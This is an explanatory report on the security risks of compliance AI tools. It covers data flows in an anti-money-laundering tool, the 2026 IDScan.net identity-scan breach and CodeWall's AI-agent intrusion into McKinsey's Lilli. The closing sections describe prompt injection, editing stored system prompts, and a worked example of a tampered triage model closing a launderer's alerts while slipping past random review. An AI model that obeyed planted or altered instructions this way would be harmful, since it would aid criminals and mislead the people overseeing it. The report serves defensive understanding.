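# Compliance AI as a security target: how one breach can expose many organisations' sensitive data

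## What a compliance AI is and what data it stores

A compliance AI is an AI system that an organisation uses to meet a legal or contractual duty. A bank must know who its customers are and report suspected money laundering. A broker must supervise what its staff write to clients. A software company that sells to hospitals may have to show an auditor that its security works. These duties require a lot of reading and comparing, so firms increasingly use software to do the work. Most of these duties also involve regulated data, which firms must handle under rules set by law or a regulator. Examples include identity documents, health records, bank transactions and reports on suspicious customers.

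The products fall roughly into four kinds. Identity verification tools read a passport or driving licence, often compare its photograph with a new picture of the customer's face, and return a verdict. Anti-money-laundering tools check customers and payments for signs of attempts to disguise the origin of criminal money. Surveillance tools search staff e-mails, chats and call transcripts for signs of insider dealing or mis-selling. Audit automation tools collect the evidence outside auditors ask for, such as access lists, system settings and written policies, and may draft the accompanying documents. Audit tools usually hold fewer customer records than the others, but they can hold a description of a company's defences and the credentials to log in and inspect them.

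*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, surveyed 352 financial firms as well as vendors and regulators. It found that 52% of the firms were piloting or using AI for anti-money-laundering and identity checks, counted together. Pilots outnumbered full deployments, which probably explains why other surveys give much lower numbers. The analyst firm Chartis Research found that just over 20% of banks had AI fully operational in transaction monitoring, and SAS's *Anti-money laundering pros find expanding uses for AI. But adoption remains slow*, based on a survey of 850 specialists, put adoption at 18%. Together, these figures suggest that about half of financial firms are at least trying these tools and perhaps a fifth depend on them. The Cambridge figure may be too high, since 203 of the 352 firms were fintechs, which adopt AI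 faster than older institutions.

Adoption of AI for message surveillance and audit automation is harder to measure. The Cambridge researchers had no category for either, and their nearest one, regulatory compliance, covered 63% of the firms with mature AI programmes and 34% of the rest. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, found that its members use generative AI most often to summarise documents and extract information from them, according to InvestmentNews' *What wealth firms should take away from FINRA's new Gen AI focus*. Surveillance and audit preparation consist largely of those two tasks, but the finding doesn't show how many firms use AI for either purpose.

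Much of this software runs on other companies' computers. A 2026 survey of 196 British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 86% used AI, and that outside suppliers provided 39% of all their AI systems and 53% of the ones they rated most material (DIGIT, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*, 2026). *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had bought, against 77% for those they had built. For bought systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. The survey covers every use of AI, not just compliance. Still, if a customer asked one of these firms where her data goes inside a bought tool, the firm would quite likely have to ask the vendor.

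### One customer's record in an anti-money-laundering tool

A fictional self-employed carpenter has banked with the same lender for ten years. One month, several cash deposits arrive in her account and leave within a day for an account abroad. The route her data takes is based on two real designs. The first is Google Cloud's AML AI, which gives each customer of a bank a risk score. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, a language-model tool that drafts reports on suspicious customers and that six investigators at a large fintech company tried out. A bank might use only one of these functions, or rent both from a single vendor.

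The bank starts copying the carpenter's data before anybody suspects her. Google Cloud's *AML input data model* includes fields for her date of birth, occupation, nationality, tax residence, marital status, education and estimated assets. It also covers every account she holds and every payment in or out, with details of the other party. When any of her details change, the bank adds a new row and keeps the old one, because the tool has to reconstruct what the bank knew on any past date. Google Cloud's *Understand data scope and duration* gives a formula for how many months of data are needed: the number of monthly periods the tool will evaluate, plus the number of earlier months it looks back over, minus one. For payments in one version of the product, that comes to 18 + 13 − 1 = 30 months, and Google advises 36 months for a first test. Former customers stay in the dataset if they held an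 account at any time in the period. Because the carpenter is self-employed, she may appear twice, once among retail customers and once in the separate dataset for businesses.

This intake copy belongs to the bank but is stored in BigQuery, Google's cloud database. Google tells banks to identify customers by a pseudonym or an internal number, and no production version of the product uses names or street addresses. A bank may also round a birth date to the first of the month. Someone who stole only these tables would have detailed financial records without names, but might well be able to identify a customer from her occupation, birth date and pattern of payments.

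Google Cloud's *AML output data model* describes two new tables that the tool writes. One holds a score between 0 and 1 for each customer, and the other lists the types of behaviour that contributed to the score, such as unusual incoming wire transfers. If the carpenter's score is high enough to raise an alert, the bank opens a case. Google Cloud's *Lifecycle of a risk case* explains that alerts can also come from an older system or from a relationship manager's suspicion, and that each customer in a case has a separate investigation, recorded as a series of events. These tables are the beginning of an output store, which is the saved results of an AI system. The bank holds them, again in Google's cloud.

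The drafting tool now gathers the data for her case. In Naik and colleagues' design, a parsing step turns transaction records, account details, customer identifiers and risk signals into structured summaries. Another component checks customers' messages and payment notes for anomalies. The stored copy is a short account of one person, made from records that an investigator would otherwise have had to open one by one. If the bank rents the tool, the vendor holds that copy.

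A language model cannot take in a bank's whole archive, so many tools first search for the relevant passages and give the model only those, a step called retrieval. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) uses retrieval to gather four things for each alert: guidance on laundering methods, background on the customer, the trigger of the alert and the linked transactions. Retrieval commonly relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software splits documents into passages and stores an embedding of each in an index. When a question arrives, it finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. The index usually contains the passages themselves too, and researchers have recovered text from embeddings alone. Whoever hosts the index, often the vendor or a database company working for it, therefore has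 a searchable copy of the carpenter's file. Some operators have left such indexes open to anyone. According to the OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems*, the security company Legit Security found hundreds of language-model servers and vector databases, which store embeddings, leaking e-mails, financial records and access keys. Operators have since secured most of the affected servers.

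The tool then sends the bundle to a language model. Among the financial firms in the Cambridge survey, 63% build on models from outside companies, so the bundle often leaves both the bank and the vendor for an inference provider, a company that runs AI models for other companies and returns the results. The provider may keep a copy for some time, depending on its contract. Naik and colleagues try to make that copy harmless with software that masks sensitive details before the text goes out and restores the real values in the draft. The design is sensible but has two weaknesses. First, to undo the masks, the system has to keep a list of which mask stands for which person, at least while the case is in progress, and that list is itself a small but valuable store of data. Second, the six investigators rated the quality of the drafts and the detection modules, so their scores don't measure how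 many names go unmasked.

The tool returns a draft suspicious activity report, which American banks must file with the Treasury's financial crime unit, normally within 30 days of first detecting the activity. The draft contains the carpenter's name, address, date of birth, Social Security number and accounts, and explains who did what, when, where and how. An analyst corrects it and may add a note, such as *customer says the cash came from a barn conversion, no invoices seen*. The tool captures these edits to improve later drafts. It also keeps earlier reports and the outcomes of investigations in a permanent memory, so that new reports resemble old ones. The note and the report are therefore stored in at least two places, the bank's case file and the tool's memory, which the vendor may hold.

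The log is a copy that supervisors encourage. FINRA's 2026 oversight report gives logging prompts and outputs as an example of how to monitor generative AI, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) notes. Nobody can investigate a wrong answer without a record of the question. But a full log of the model call repeats the whole bundle about the carpenter in plain text, unless the tool logs the masked version. The bank, the vendor and the inference provider may each keep such a log, and engineers who don't need access to the case file may be able to read it.

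Backups create further copies of all this data. Google Cloud's *Understand the AML data model and requirements* recommends taking a snapshot of the tables so that the bank can later show exactly which data the tool worked on. If the bank afterwards deletes the carpenter's row from the live table, the row remains in the snapshot.

Her record is also used to develop the AI. The same dataset is used to tune the scoring tool, train the model and test it on past months, and the outcome of her case becomes a training example for the next model. Google Cloud strongly recommends that banks include events marking when suspicious activity began and ended, for best performance. Naik and colleagues tested their drafts against a set of reports written and marked up by experts, and used an outside model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as one of the graders. Unless the testers mask or invent such cases, another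 company receives the text, and the development team, which would not normally need to know the carpenter's name, keeps a test set.

### Why a copy can be worth more than the original

Most of what the tool holds about the carpenter already existed somewhere in the bank. The bare intake tables give thieves another place to find this data but add little that is new, and they may even be worth less than the bank's own records because they lack names. The later copies add more that is worth stealing.

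The bank may keep the carpenter's identity papers, payments, messages and complaints in separate databases with separate permissions, so a thief would have to get into several and work out which rows belong together. The tool needs them joined. Google requires every customer number in one table to match a row in the table of customers, for every date in the period. Parsing then makes the joined record readable. Thirty months of payments are tedious for a stranger to interpret, but a draft report explains her affairs in a page or two of prose to an official who has never heard of her.

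The tool also adds information that her bank statements never contained, such as a risk score, a suspected type of crime and a record that the bank closed her account over the case. These conclusions are useful to blackmailers, and to real launderers who want to know whether a bank has noticed them. Investigators have to write these reports without tipping off the subject. The conclusions can also be wrong. The barn conversion may have been genuine, but a stolen file with the words "suspected money laundering" would still be linked to her, and she could not change it as she could a password. If a security team had to pick one store to protect first, the drafts and finished reports would be a reasonable choice, well ahead of the much larger intake tables.

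### What a break-in can reach and do

A vendor that runs the tool for the carpenter's bank probably runs it for other banks too. Each client organisation with data on the shared platform is called a tenant. The vendor may pass tenants' data to other companies, called subprocessors, such as an inference provider or a firm that hosts logs. The parts connect using credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program into a system. The drafting tool might have one credential for the bank's archive, another for the index and a third for the model. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to get in or get data out, and every additional copy and connection enlarges it.

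Blast radius is how much data and how many other systems an attacker can reach through one compromised account, key or component. If a thief steals the password of the analyst who handled the carpenter's case, and the bank has set permissions narrowly, the thief sees only that analyst's cases. Suppose the thief instead steals the key that the vendor's software uses to read its index, and the vendor uses a single key for all tenants. This theft may be no harder to carry out, but it puts the data of every bank's customers on the platform within reach.

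Intruders also do different things once inside a system. People usually use "breach" to mean that an intruder has read data. Reading leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice it without good access records, and the intruder still knows what the files contained after the system is repaired.

Altering data or instructions requires write access, which intruders do not always get. An intruder who has it could close the carpenter's alert, or a real launderer's. Because case outcomes also train the next model, the false entry might keep affecting scores long after the case is closed. Language-model tools can also be attacked through the system prompt, the standing instructions for how the model should behave in a product. If the vendor keeps the prompt in an ordinary database, a person who can edit that one row can change the tool's behaviour for every analyst who uses it. Sometimes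 an attacker needs no login. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material the model will read, such as a payment reference, and the model treats the text as instructions.

An intruder may also be looking for credentials rather than information about the carpenter or any other customer. A compliance tool needs credentials to collect its data, and they turn up in settings, logs and backups as well as in the places meant for them. With a copied key, the intruder can enter the bank's archive or the vendor's account at the inference provider and appear to be the tool. That system's defenders see a familiar program logging in with a valid key, so the damage may first be discovered at a company whose own software had no flaw.

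## IDScan.net: identity scans collected for routine checks and stolen in bulk

IDScan.net is a Louisiana company whose software reads and checks identity documents. A clerk scans a customer's driving licence, the software reports whether it looks genuine and whether the customer is old enough, and a copy usually goes to IDScan.net's cloud. Some clients, such as banks and cannabis shops, are legally required to make these checks, while car rental firms and retailers mostly want to prevent fraud. IDScan.net says it performs more than 21 million verifications a month at over 20,000 locations. In 2026 an intruder got into the company's cloud and reached documents collected by unrelated businesses that used its service.

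### From a sale listing to a letter from Congress

On 31 August 2026 a new user of Exploit, a Russian cybercrime forum, advertised a service called Nexus that sold scans of North American identity documents. The seller's free sample was the driving licence of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime. His report the next day (Krebs on Security, 2026) listed the advertised stock: more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada, over 10 million identification cards, over three million travel documents or international IDs, and at least 579,000 medical cards.

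The sellers did not name their victim but claimed "persistent access to a major identity verification company" and to its customers, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Investigates Possible Breach of Millions of American IDs*. Many of the file names included a date and time, which Krebs used to work out where the images came from. He asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to search for their licences. Nexus had nine of them, and all nine people had travelled on or very close to the dates on their images. The scans did not appear to come from airport security, because Krebs had shown a passport there and two federal employees had used other government identification. But several of the travellers had rented cars from Hertz. Krebs and his mother had handed their licences to the same Hertz clerk at the same moment, and the timestamps on their images were seconds apart.

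On the trip that matched his scan, the security researcher Zach Edwards had visited a Planet 13 cannabis shop in Las Vegas, the only place he was certain had scanned his licence. He had not rented a car. IDScan.net listed Hertz as a client and had announced an exclusive agreement with Planet 13 in 2022. The evidence was circumstantial but strong, because few companies could have handled scans for both businesses.

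FBI agents told Krebs on 1 September that their New Orleans office had opened an investigation that day. Shortly after he published, a one-line notice that the service had ended replaced the Nexus login page. Nobody has reported how many records buyers had taken by then.

On 4 September, IDScan.net posted a notice on a page that it had told search engines not to index. TechCrunch drew attention to the page six days later, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026). At first the company wrote only that an intruder "may have accessed and/or copied" data in its clients' cloud accounts. It was more definite in the version of 29 September, *Notification of Data Security Incident* (IDScan.net, 2026), which gave 4 April to 2 September as the period of unauthorised access and named VeriScan, the platform on which clients manage their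 scans, as the only product involved. The company also wrote that it knew of no misuse of the data, presumably meaning fraud against individuals, since criminals had already put the scans up for sale.

The company said it learned of the breach around 1 September from information it received, including from the FBI. By its own dates, the intruder had had access for almost five months before outsiders alerted the company.

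Lawsuits followed within days. Abdullahi (2026), in *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach*, counted four proposed class actions by 7 September. Law360's *Pot Co. Planet 13 Sued Over Alleged ID Scan Data Breach* reports a proposed class action against one of IDScan.net's clients, the cannabis chain Planet 13, over customers' leaked IDs. No court has ruled on these allegations. IDScan.net's standard contract gives a client in Planet 13's position little protection. Under the *Master Services Agreement* of March 2026, the client must cover the company's costs if outsiders sue over data the client supplied, while the company's liability for a product is capped at the fees the client paid for it in the previous twelve months. The most expensive plan listed in IDScan.net's *ID fraud prevention software* costs $1,690 a year per device, so a shop with one scanner could recover up to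 about that much, unless it had negotiated other terms or a court set the limit aside.

On 23 November six members of Congress from both parties wrote to IDScan.net and four other identity verification companies: Clear Secure, Intellicheck, ID.me and Persona Identities. They asked how the companies secure, share and retain personal data, and urged them to collect and keep less of it (Krebs, 2026, *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*). They were also worried about foreign governments, which can learn how Americans behave from commercial data tied to official documents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*). Such data includes dated scans from a cannabis shop or a rental desk. The letter doesn't require the companies to delete data, and IDScan.net had already answered many of the lawmakers' questions in its help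 pages.

### What the conflicting figures count

The 153 million figure is the sellers' count of licences. Krebs checked it by running an empty search on Nexus, which returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, or around 172 million documents of all kinds. The site therefore listed about as many entries as advertised, but the sellers controlled the search page, so the check can't show that every entry was genuine or belonged to a different person.

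IDScan.net's much lower figure is an estimate of the number of people affected, which the company put at 13 to 15 million in a 17 September filing to the Illinois attorney general (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). The company called this range preliminary, did not explain how it had calculated the numbers, and said it had not seen all the stolen data. Gonzales (2026), in *IDScan Breach Filing*, later reported a filing that listed 13 million.

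Repeat visits could explain part of the gap, since a regular customer of a cannabis shop may have many scans on file. To explain all of it, each person would need an average of ten to twelve licence scans, which seems high for a client list that includes car rental firms. Krebs's small search also suggests that more people were affected than the company estimated. Fifteen million people are about one in twenty adults in the two countries, yet he found nine in a group of little more than a dozen. This is weak evidence, because his friends and relatives are not a random sample and some of them travelled together. Still, the company's estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. The sellers' number is best read as a count of listings, although some news reports have described it as 150 million people.

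The accounts also conflict on when the theft began. The sellers wrote that they had been "continuously exfiltrating new data for over a year". IDScan.net's public notice puts the start at 4 April 2026, and Whittaker found a start date of 1 April in the Illinois filing. The scan of Krebs's licence dates from June 2025, but it is consistent with either account, because VeriScan would by default still have held it in April 2026, when a thief could have taken it. The company hasn't revealed whether it has complete access logs. If it doesn't, its April date may only be the earliest date for which evidence survives.

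New material was certainly arriving until the end. The number of licences on Nexus rose by nearly 400,000 in a day, more than half the number of scans IDScan.net handles on an average day, and Edwards's scan was only weeks old.

Nobody has publicly identified the intruders or explained how they got in. IDScan.net told Illinois it had restricted or shut down some of its APIs, the interfaces through which other programs fetch data, including those for client accounts. That would fit a stolen key or a badly protected interface, but the company may simply have been tightening security wherever it could. The thieves had scans from both Hertz and Planet 13, so they must either have broken into several clients' accounts separately or used one route that reached several of them, possibly all.

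It is also unclear whether the thieves demanded a ransom. IDScan.net wrote that "full access to the information required payment", which Whittaker took as a sign of extortion. The phrase could equally describe the Nexus shop, where anyone had to pay to see a full record.

An even larger figure had circulated a few months earlier, when a February 2026 report linked about a billion exposed records to IDMerit, another identity verification company. IDMerit denied it, so the figure remains disputed, and even if it is right, it counts records rather than people. IDScan.net, by contrast, has confirmed an intrusion and given regulators an estimate of how many people were affected.

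### What was in a record, and why a forger would want it

The record for Krebs's licence held six image files, showing the front and back in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. Other records had fewer images or none. This fits IDScan.net's price list, where infrared and ultraviolet scanning come only with the top plan and need special hardware.

IDScan.net's developer guide *Authentication* lists the same six pictures as the inputs to its forgery check. IDScan.net's *ID Authentication software* describes what the software checks for in them. Most licences have symbols or text that appear only under ultraviolet light. Infrared light may reveal a second print of the photograph, the holder's name or number, or special lines. The software compares the pictures with a template for that state's licence and flags marks that are missing or should not be there. It also checks that the text printed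 on the front matches the data in the barcode on the back.

A forger who has only an ordinary photograph of a licence has to guess at the hidden marks. The stolen set of images shows those marks, the barcode and a real person's details as they appear to the kind of scanner the forgery has to get past. Krebs reported in December that experts had warned such images could serve as a template for fakes designed to defeat automated checks. IDScan.net had described much the same danger in its own marketing, where it wrote that fraudsters use AI to analyse genuine documents and reverse-engineer their designs.

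The stolen scans give forgers limited help. Anybody with an ultraviolet lamp can already study the marks on their own licence, and a forger who knows what a mark looks like must still print it in the right ink. But the scans include successive designs from many states and provinces, which would otherwise be hard to collect. And a forger might not need to print anything to pass a check that accepts uploaded pictures.

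For most people in the database, ordinary identity theft is the greater risk. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera whose own licence was on Nexus, told Krebs that lenders commonly accept a driving licence as proof of identity for a new line of credit. Baldwin also worried about people in hiding, such as those fleeing domestic violence or in witness protection. They can change their names and addresses, but image-matching software may still recognise their faces.

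### What the machine learning does, and who keeps the scans

IDScan.net's product uses AI for some of its checks. According to the company, its cheaper plans check the format of the data in a licence's barcode, which is enough to read a date of birth. Full document authentication adds image comparisons, which the company continuously trains three neural networks to improve. The company says the system catches up to 95% of fake IDs, but it doesn't describe the test behind that figure. The intruders took pictures that the models and clerks had finished with, and there is no sign that they attacked or deceived the models.

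The check needs the pictures only briefly, since authentication takes about 7 to 12 seconds on the four scanners that IDScan.net recommends. The software can also scan offline for up to 14 days on most plans, so at least some of its work doesn't depend on a copy in the cloud.

The client decides how long that copy is kept. According to IDScan.net's help page *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?*, a client's administrator can choose which data to collect and have records deleted automatically after periods ranging from eight hours to a year. But new accounts collect all data and retain all records unless an administrator changes the settings. The company also points out that the data can be useful for retail and marketing analysis, which gives clients a reason to keep the defaults. An option to replace licence numbers with a hash, a scrambled code that still lets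 the system recognise a returning visitor, is off by default. An older help page, *Collect All Customer Information/Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Indefinitely*, describes the same collection and retention defaults for earlier versions of VeriScan.

VeriScan makes one exception, for US military IDs. It deletes images of them automatically unless the client turns this off, because federal law restricts copying them. The company could evidently make deletion the default for other IDs too.

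Krebs reported on 2 December that customers on Basic, IDScan.net's cheapest plan, could not change the retention setting. The company's help page now lists automatic deletion for every plan, though Basic customers still can't choose to collect only part of the data. IDScan.net may have changed the product or just corrected the page.

The default may not explain every stolen scan. In another help page, *VeriScan - Do Not Collect History*, the company tells clients that Nevada is among the states that require them to purge data once they have verified an ID. Edwards's licence appeared on Nexus after a visit to a shop in Nevada. If the scan came from that shop, either the shop was keeping images that IDScan.net believed it had to delete, or the thieves copied the image before it was deleted. The second possibility matters for any client that relies on a short retention period. Deleting scans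 after 30 days protects earlier customers, but an intruder who copies new scans every day will still get them before they are deleted.

IDScan.net may have used its clients' scans to develop its AI. Its *Master Services Agreement* lets it use client data to "develop, train, and improve" its services, including its AI systems, as far as the law permits. Its *Biometric Data Policy* of August 2026 also lets it use face data for research and to improve its algorithms, and keep that data for up to three years after a person's last contact with the company. On its home page, *ID fraud prevention at scale*, IDScan.net advertises models trained on "hundreds of millions of identity documents". It does not say where the documents came from, but the more than 250 million verifications it handles each year would be an obvious source.

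The *Data Processing Addendum*, which overrides the main agreement where the two conflict, restricts how the company may use data covered by California's privacy law. It permits only specified services for the client, such as fraud prevention and age checks, and training isn't on the list. The company may use data freely once it has removed whatever identifies people, but that is hard to do with a picture of a licence without removing most of what makes it useful.

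So IDScan.net is permitted to reuse many clients' scans and quite likely did, but it has not confirmed this. No one has shown that the thieves reached a training set, either. The company's statement that the breach affected only VeriScan suggests they didn't, unless the company kept training images there too.

### Retention policies among other vendors

IDScan.net's default matters more because it is not unusual. In September 2026 kioskindustry.org, a website run by the trade body The Industry Group, examined the collection and retention policies of 26 vendors. Their products capture, read or verify government IDs at kiosks, counters and check-in desks in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Ten of the 26 published nothing about how long they keep images of IDs, according to Krebs's account of the study. Some vendors offered modes that store no image or replace it with a token,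 but they tended to mention these deep in their documentation or reserve them for more expensive plans.

The study covers what vendors publish, which may differ from what they do. Vendors may delete scans within the hour without publishing a policy, or fail to follow a strict policy they have published. The 26 companies also may not represent the whole market, since Krebs's account doesn't establish that the researchers chose them to be representative. The study does show that a business choosing among these vendors would have had to ask them how long they keep scans in order to compare them, and that its customers could not have found out at all, since a customer at a rental desk generally doesn't know which vendor is scanning her licence.

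Craig Allen Keefner, an analyst at The Industry Group, blames a design habit more than any one company. He says vendors archive scans when the business needs only a yes or no, and argues that a kiosk that keeps nothing could never have supplied a listing of 153 million licences. He is surely right about the size of the listing, since a thief would have had to collect the scans one by one as customers presented them. But an intruder who went unnoticed in such a system for five months could still have collected a great many if the images passed through the vendor's cloud to be checked.

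## McKinsey's Lilli: chats, files and instructions in one database

In early 2026 a security start-up called CodeWall found a flaw in Lilli, an AI tool at the management consultancy McKinsey. By CodeWall's account, the flaw would have let an outsider read the tool's database and rewrite the instructions that its language models followed. In the IDScan.net breach, thieves copied pictures from the company's cloud, but nothing suggests that they changed anything there.

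Lilli is an internal research assistant that McKinsey launched in 2023. Consultants use it to ask questions, analyse documents and search the firm's past research. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, more than 70% of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees use it, and they send over 500,000 prompts a month. Lilli is not a compliance AI. No law obliges McKinsey to run it, and most of what it searches is the firm's own research, not regulated data.

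Lilli is still a useful example because it has much the same parts as the tool that handled the carpenter's case. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, described them to the technology news site The Stack in early 2025. Lilli turns the firm's documents into embeddings with OpenAI's models and searches them by meaning and by keyword. Software from Cohere, another AI company, re-ranks the results, McKinsey's own filter checks them for relevance, and a model writes an answer with citations. McKinsey also built a layer that routes each request to a suitable model, because no single model was specialised enough and large ones cost too much for simple tasks. If a bank replaced the research papers with customer files, it would have something close to an alert-sorting tool. McKinsey is Lilli's only tenant, so a flaw in it doesn't directly expose other companies' systems,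 but its users' questions concern many different clients.

### How the agent got in

CodeWall sells security tests in which an AI agent looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them without human help. On 28 February 2026, the company used its agent to test Lilli, giving it no password or inside information. The agent found public API documentation for Lilli that described more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. Of these, 22 required no login.

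One of the 22 wrote users' searches to the database and had a flaw called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to many databases. In an SQL injection, a program puts text it has received into a command without keeping the text separate from the command, so an outsider can add commands of their own. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that programmers have known about this kind of bug since the 1990s. In Lilli, the flaw was in a part of the request that scanners rarely check. CodeWall says that within two hours its agent could read and write to the entire production database, the one employees were using.

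Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of AI processing. He also said that a widely used free scanner missed the flaw when CodeWall tried it, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed it for more than two years. His claim about McKinsey's testing is second-hand.

CodeWall e-mailed McKinsey on 1 March. The next day McKinsey closed the open endpoints, took a development system offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March.

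### What each kind of data reveals

CodeWall listed five types of data, each of which would be useful to a different kind of thief: 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, 3.68 million passages from indexed documents and 95 configurations of prompts and models.

The total number of messages is plausible. CodeWall gives a minimum of 500,000 prompts a month, which, with one answer each, would make at least 38 million messages from January 2023 to February 2026. Lilli stored the messages as plain text, and they show what people wanted to know before they had decided anything. A finished report on a merger gives the conclusion, but the questions that led to it may show who is thinking of buying, what worries them and which options they have dropped. In a bank's tool, the equivalent would be an analyst's questions about the carpenter, including suspicions that the analyst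 abandoned and never put in the case file.

It is less clear how much of the files the agent could see. Of the 728,000 files, CodeWall counted 192,000 PDFs, 93,000 spreadsheets, 93,000 slide decks and 58,000 Word documents, which leaves 292,000 of other kinds. It wrote that "the filenames alone were sensitive" and mentioned direct download links. But FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack*, which summarises a Financial Times report, mentions access only to the names of documents, and according to CyberMaterial's *McKinsey fixes AI system after hack*, McKinsey maintained that the contents were never really at risk. Even so, file names can reveal a lot. If a bank's tool held a file called "suspicious activity report, draft 3" with the carpenter's name in the title, anyone who saw the title would learn that the bank was preparing a report on her, which the bank must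 keep from her.

The list of accounts matters mainly because it can connect messages to named people. By CodeWall's figures, it has about 14,000 more entries than the firm has employees, so some probably belong to former staff, contractors or testers. CodeWall's agent also used a second flaw to read individual employees' search histories, which, as DHInsights points out, showed what specific consultants were researching. A thief interested in one deal could start with the people working on it instead of searching through 46.5 million messages.

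The indexed passages contain finished work, which CodeWall describes as decades of McKinsey's research and methods. A competitor would probably want them more than anything else on the list. Lilli's library has more than 100,000 documents, so 3.68 million passages comes to at most about 37 per document, which is plausible. If the passages were readable, as CodeWall says, a thief would not need to recover any text from embeddings. An intruder who couldn't open a file might also have read most of it in pieces from the index, which complicates McKinsey's position on the files. However, the passages may come from the firm's research library and the 728,000 files from consultants' uploads, in which case CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts could both be right.

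Some of the data had also left McKinsey. CodeWall reported 1.1 million files and 217,000 messages from AI agents passing through outside companies' APIs, and more than 266,000 searchable indexes at OpenAI. CodeWall doesn't make clear whether its agent could open this material or only saw records of it.

The 95 configurations covered 12 types of model, and McKinsey's routing layer is probably why there were so many. They specified how each model should behave, what it should refuse to do and which models Lilli used. They contain little or nothing about clients or employees, so a firm that ranked its data stores by how much personal data they held would put this one last. In a compliance tool, though, the instructions might describe what a bank treats as suspicious, and a launderer who had read them could stay just inside the limits.

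### Changing the advice

According to CodeWall, Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as the chats, so an attacker could have changed them with a single command and no new software release. This differs from prompt injection, where planted text has to override the system prompt, because the attacker could have edited the prompt itself. CodeWall suggests that an attacker could have skewed financial models and recommendations, removed the rules on what Lilli may disclose, or made it put confidential information into answers that consultants would paste into documents for clients.

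*Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), by Jon Iwry of Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, treats this as a separate harm from theft because it damages the decisions people make with the tool.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort its money-laundering alerts. The model reads each alert and either closes it with a written reason or passes it to an analyst. It receives 1,000 alerts a week and closes 900. One of the bank's clients, an importer that is laundering money, sets off three alerts a week, and the model passes all three to an analyst. Then someone with write access to the system prompt adds a sentence saying that the bank's lawyers have reviewed the importer's payments and found them low-risk. The model starts closing those three alerts as well.

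The share of closed alerts rises from 90% to 90.3%, which nobody would notice. Suppose the bank also has a reviewer recheck a random 2% of closed alerts. The importer sets off 78 alerts in six months, so the chance that at least one of them is rechecked is 1 − 0.98^78, or about 79%. The reviewer would therefore probably find a bad closure, but would most likely see only one or two among roughly 470 rechecked alerts and could easily attribute them to the model's ordinary mistakes. To discover the tampering, the reviewer would have to ask for the source of the statement that the lawyers had cleared this client.

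Restoring the prompt would then take a minute, but finding the decisions it affected could take much longer. If the bank keeps dated versions of the prompt, it can rerun the alerts closed since the change. Without them, it can't be sure when the tampering began or whether there were other edits, and it may have to recheck all the closures, more than 23,000 in six months. By then it has also missed the deadlines for reporting the importer. Wharton advises asking after any incident whether someone altered the model's behaviour and whether earlier outputs need rechecking, and investigators who looked only for stolen data would learn neither.

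This kind of attack has limits. The model might not follow the added sentence every time, or might quote it in its reasons, where an analyst could spot it. The change would achieve much less at a bank where an analyst reads every alert, and nothing against a scoring model that uses only tables of data and has no system prompt. The attacker also needs a particular client to protect, because making the model overlook one importer is useful mainly to that importer, whereas stolen licence scans can be sold to thousands of buyers.

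CodeWall also wrote that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The security commentator Edward Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, calls this too absolute, since some firms log database changes and keep earlier versions of their configurations. The correction is fair, but a firm whose database can be accessed without a login may not keep careful records of edits either.

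### What the agent could reach and what it took

McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and told The Stack it had fixed the problem within hours. It said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or any other unauthorised party. This is hard to reconcile at first with 46.5 million readable messages, many of them presumably about client work.

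Kiledjian argues that CodeWall blurred the difference between what an intruder could have reached, what its agent opened and what it copied. CodeWall's totals mostly describe what was within reach, while McKinsey's statement is about what anyone opened, so both can be true. CodeWall says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaws and their scope. Kiledjian also doubts the two-hour timeline, because this type of flaw usually yields data slowly. But the totals may be row counts, which an agent can get from a database without reading the rows. That would fit both the short time and McKinsey's findings. The agent did retrieve some live data, including at least one employee's identifier.

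McKinsey's statement also covers only client information, not employees' other messages, the firm's own research or the prompts. Its finding of "no evidence" is less reassuring if the access records are incomplete. Lilli had been running for more than two years, and Kiledjian thinks the nine days between discovery and publication were very little time to rule out earlier intruders.

Others repeated both McKinsey's and CodeWall's claims in stronger form. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) says "no client data was compromised", a stronger claim than McKinsey made to The Stack. The Wharton article and a security director quoted by The Stack both mention 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall had counted 95 configurations and said separately that the prompts were writable. It doesn't report changing any prompts.

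CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the case sound dramatic. Its account ends with an invitation to potential customers, and The Decoder describes the hack as the company's calling card. This motive may have influenced how CodeWall described the agent's independence. CodeWall wrote that the agent suggested McKinsey as a target by itself, but Price told The Stack that he had prompted a model to look for high-profile organisations with public policies on reporting security flaws. Price regards such a policy as permission to test, but Kiledjian points out that nobody has confirmed that McKinsey's policy covered Lilli's live database.

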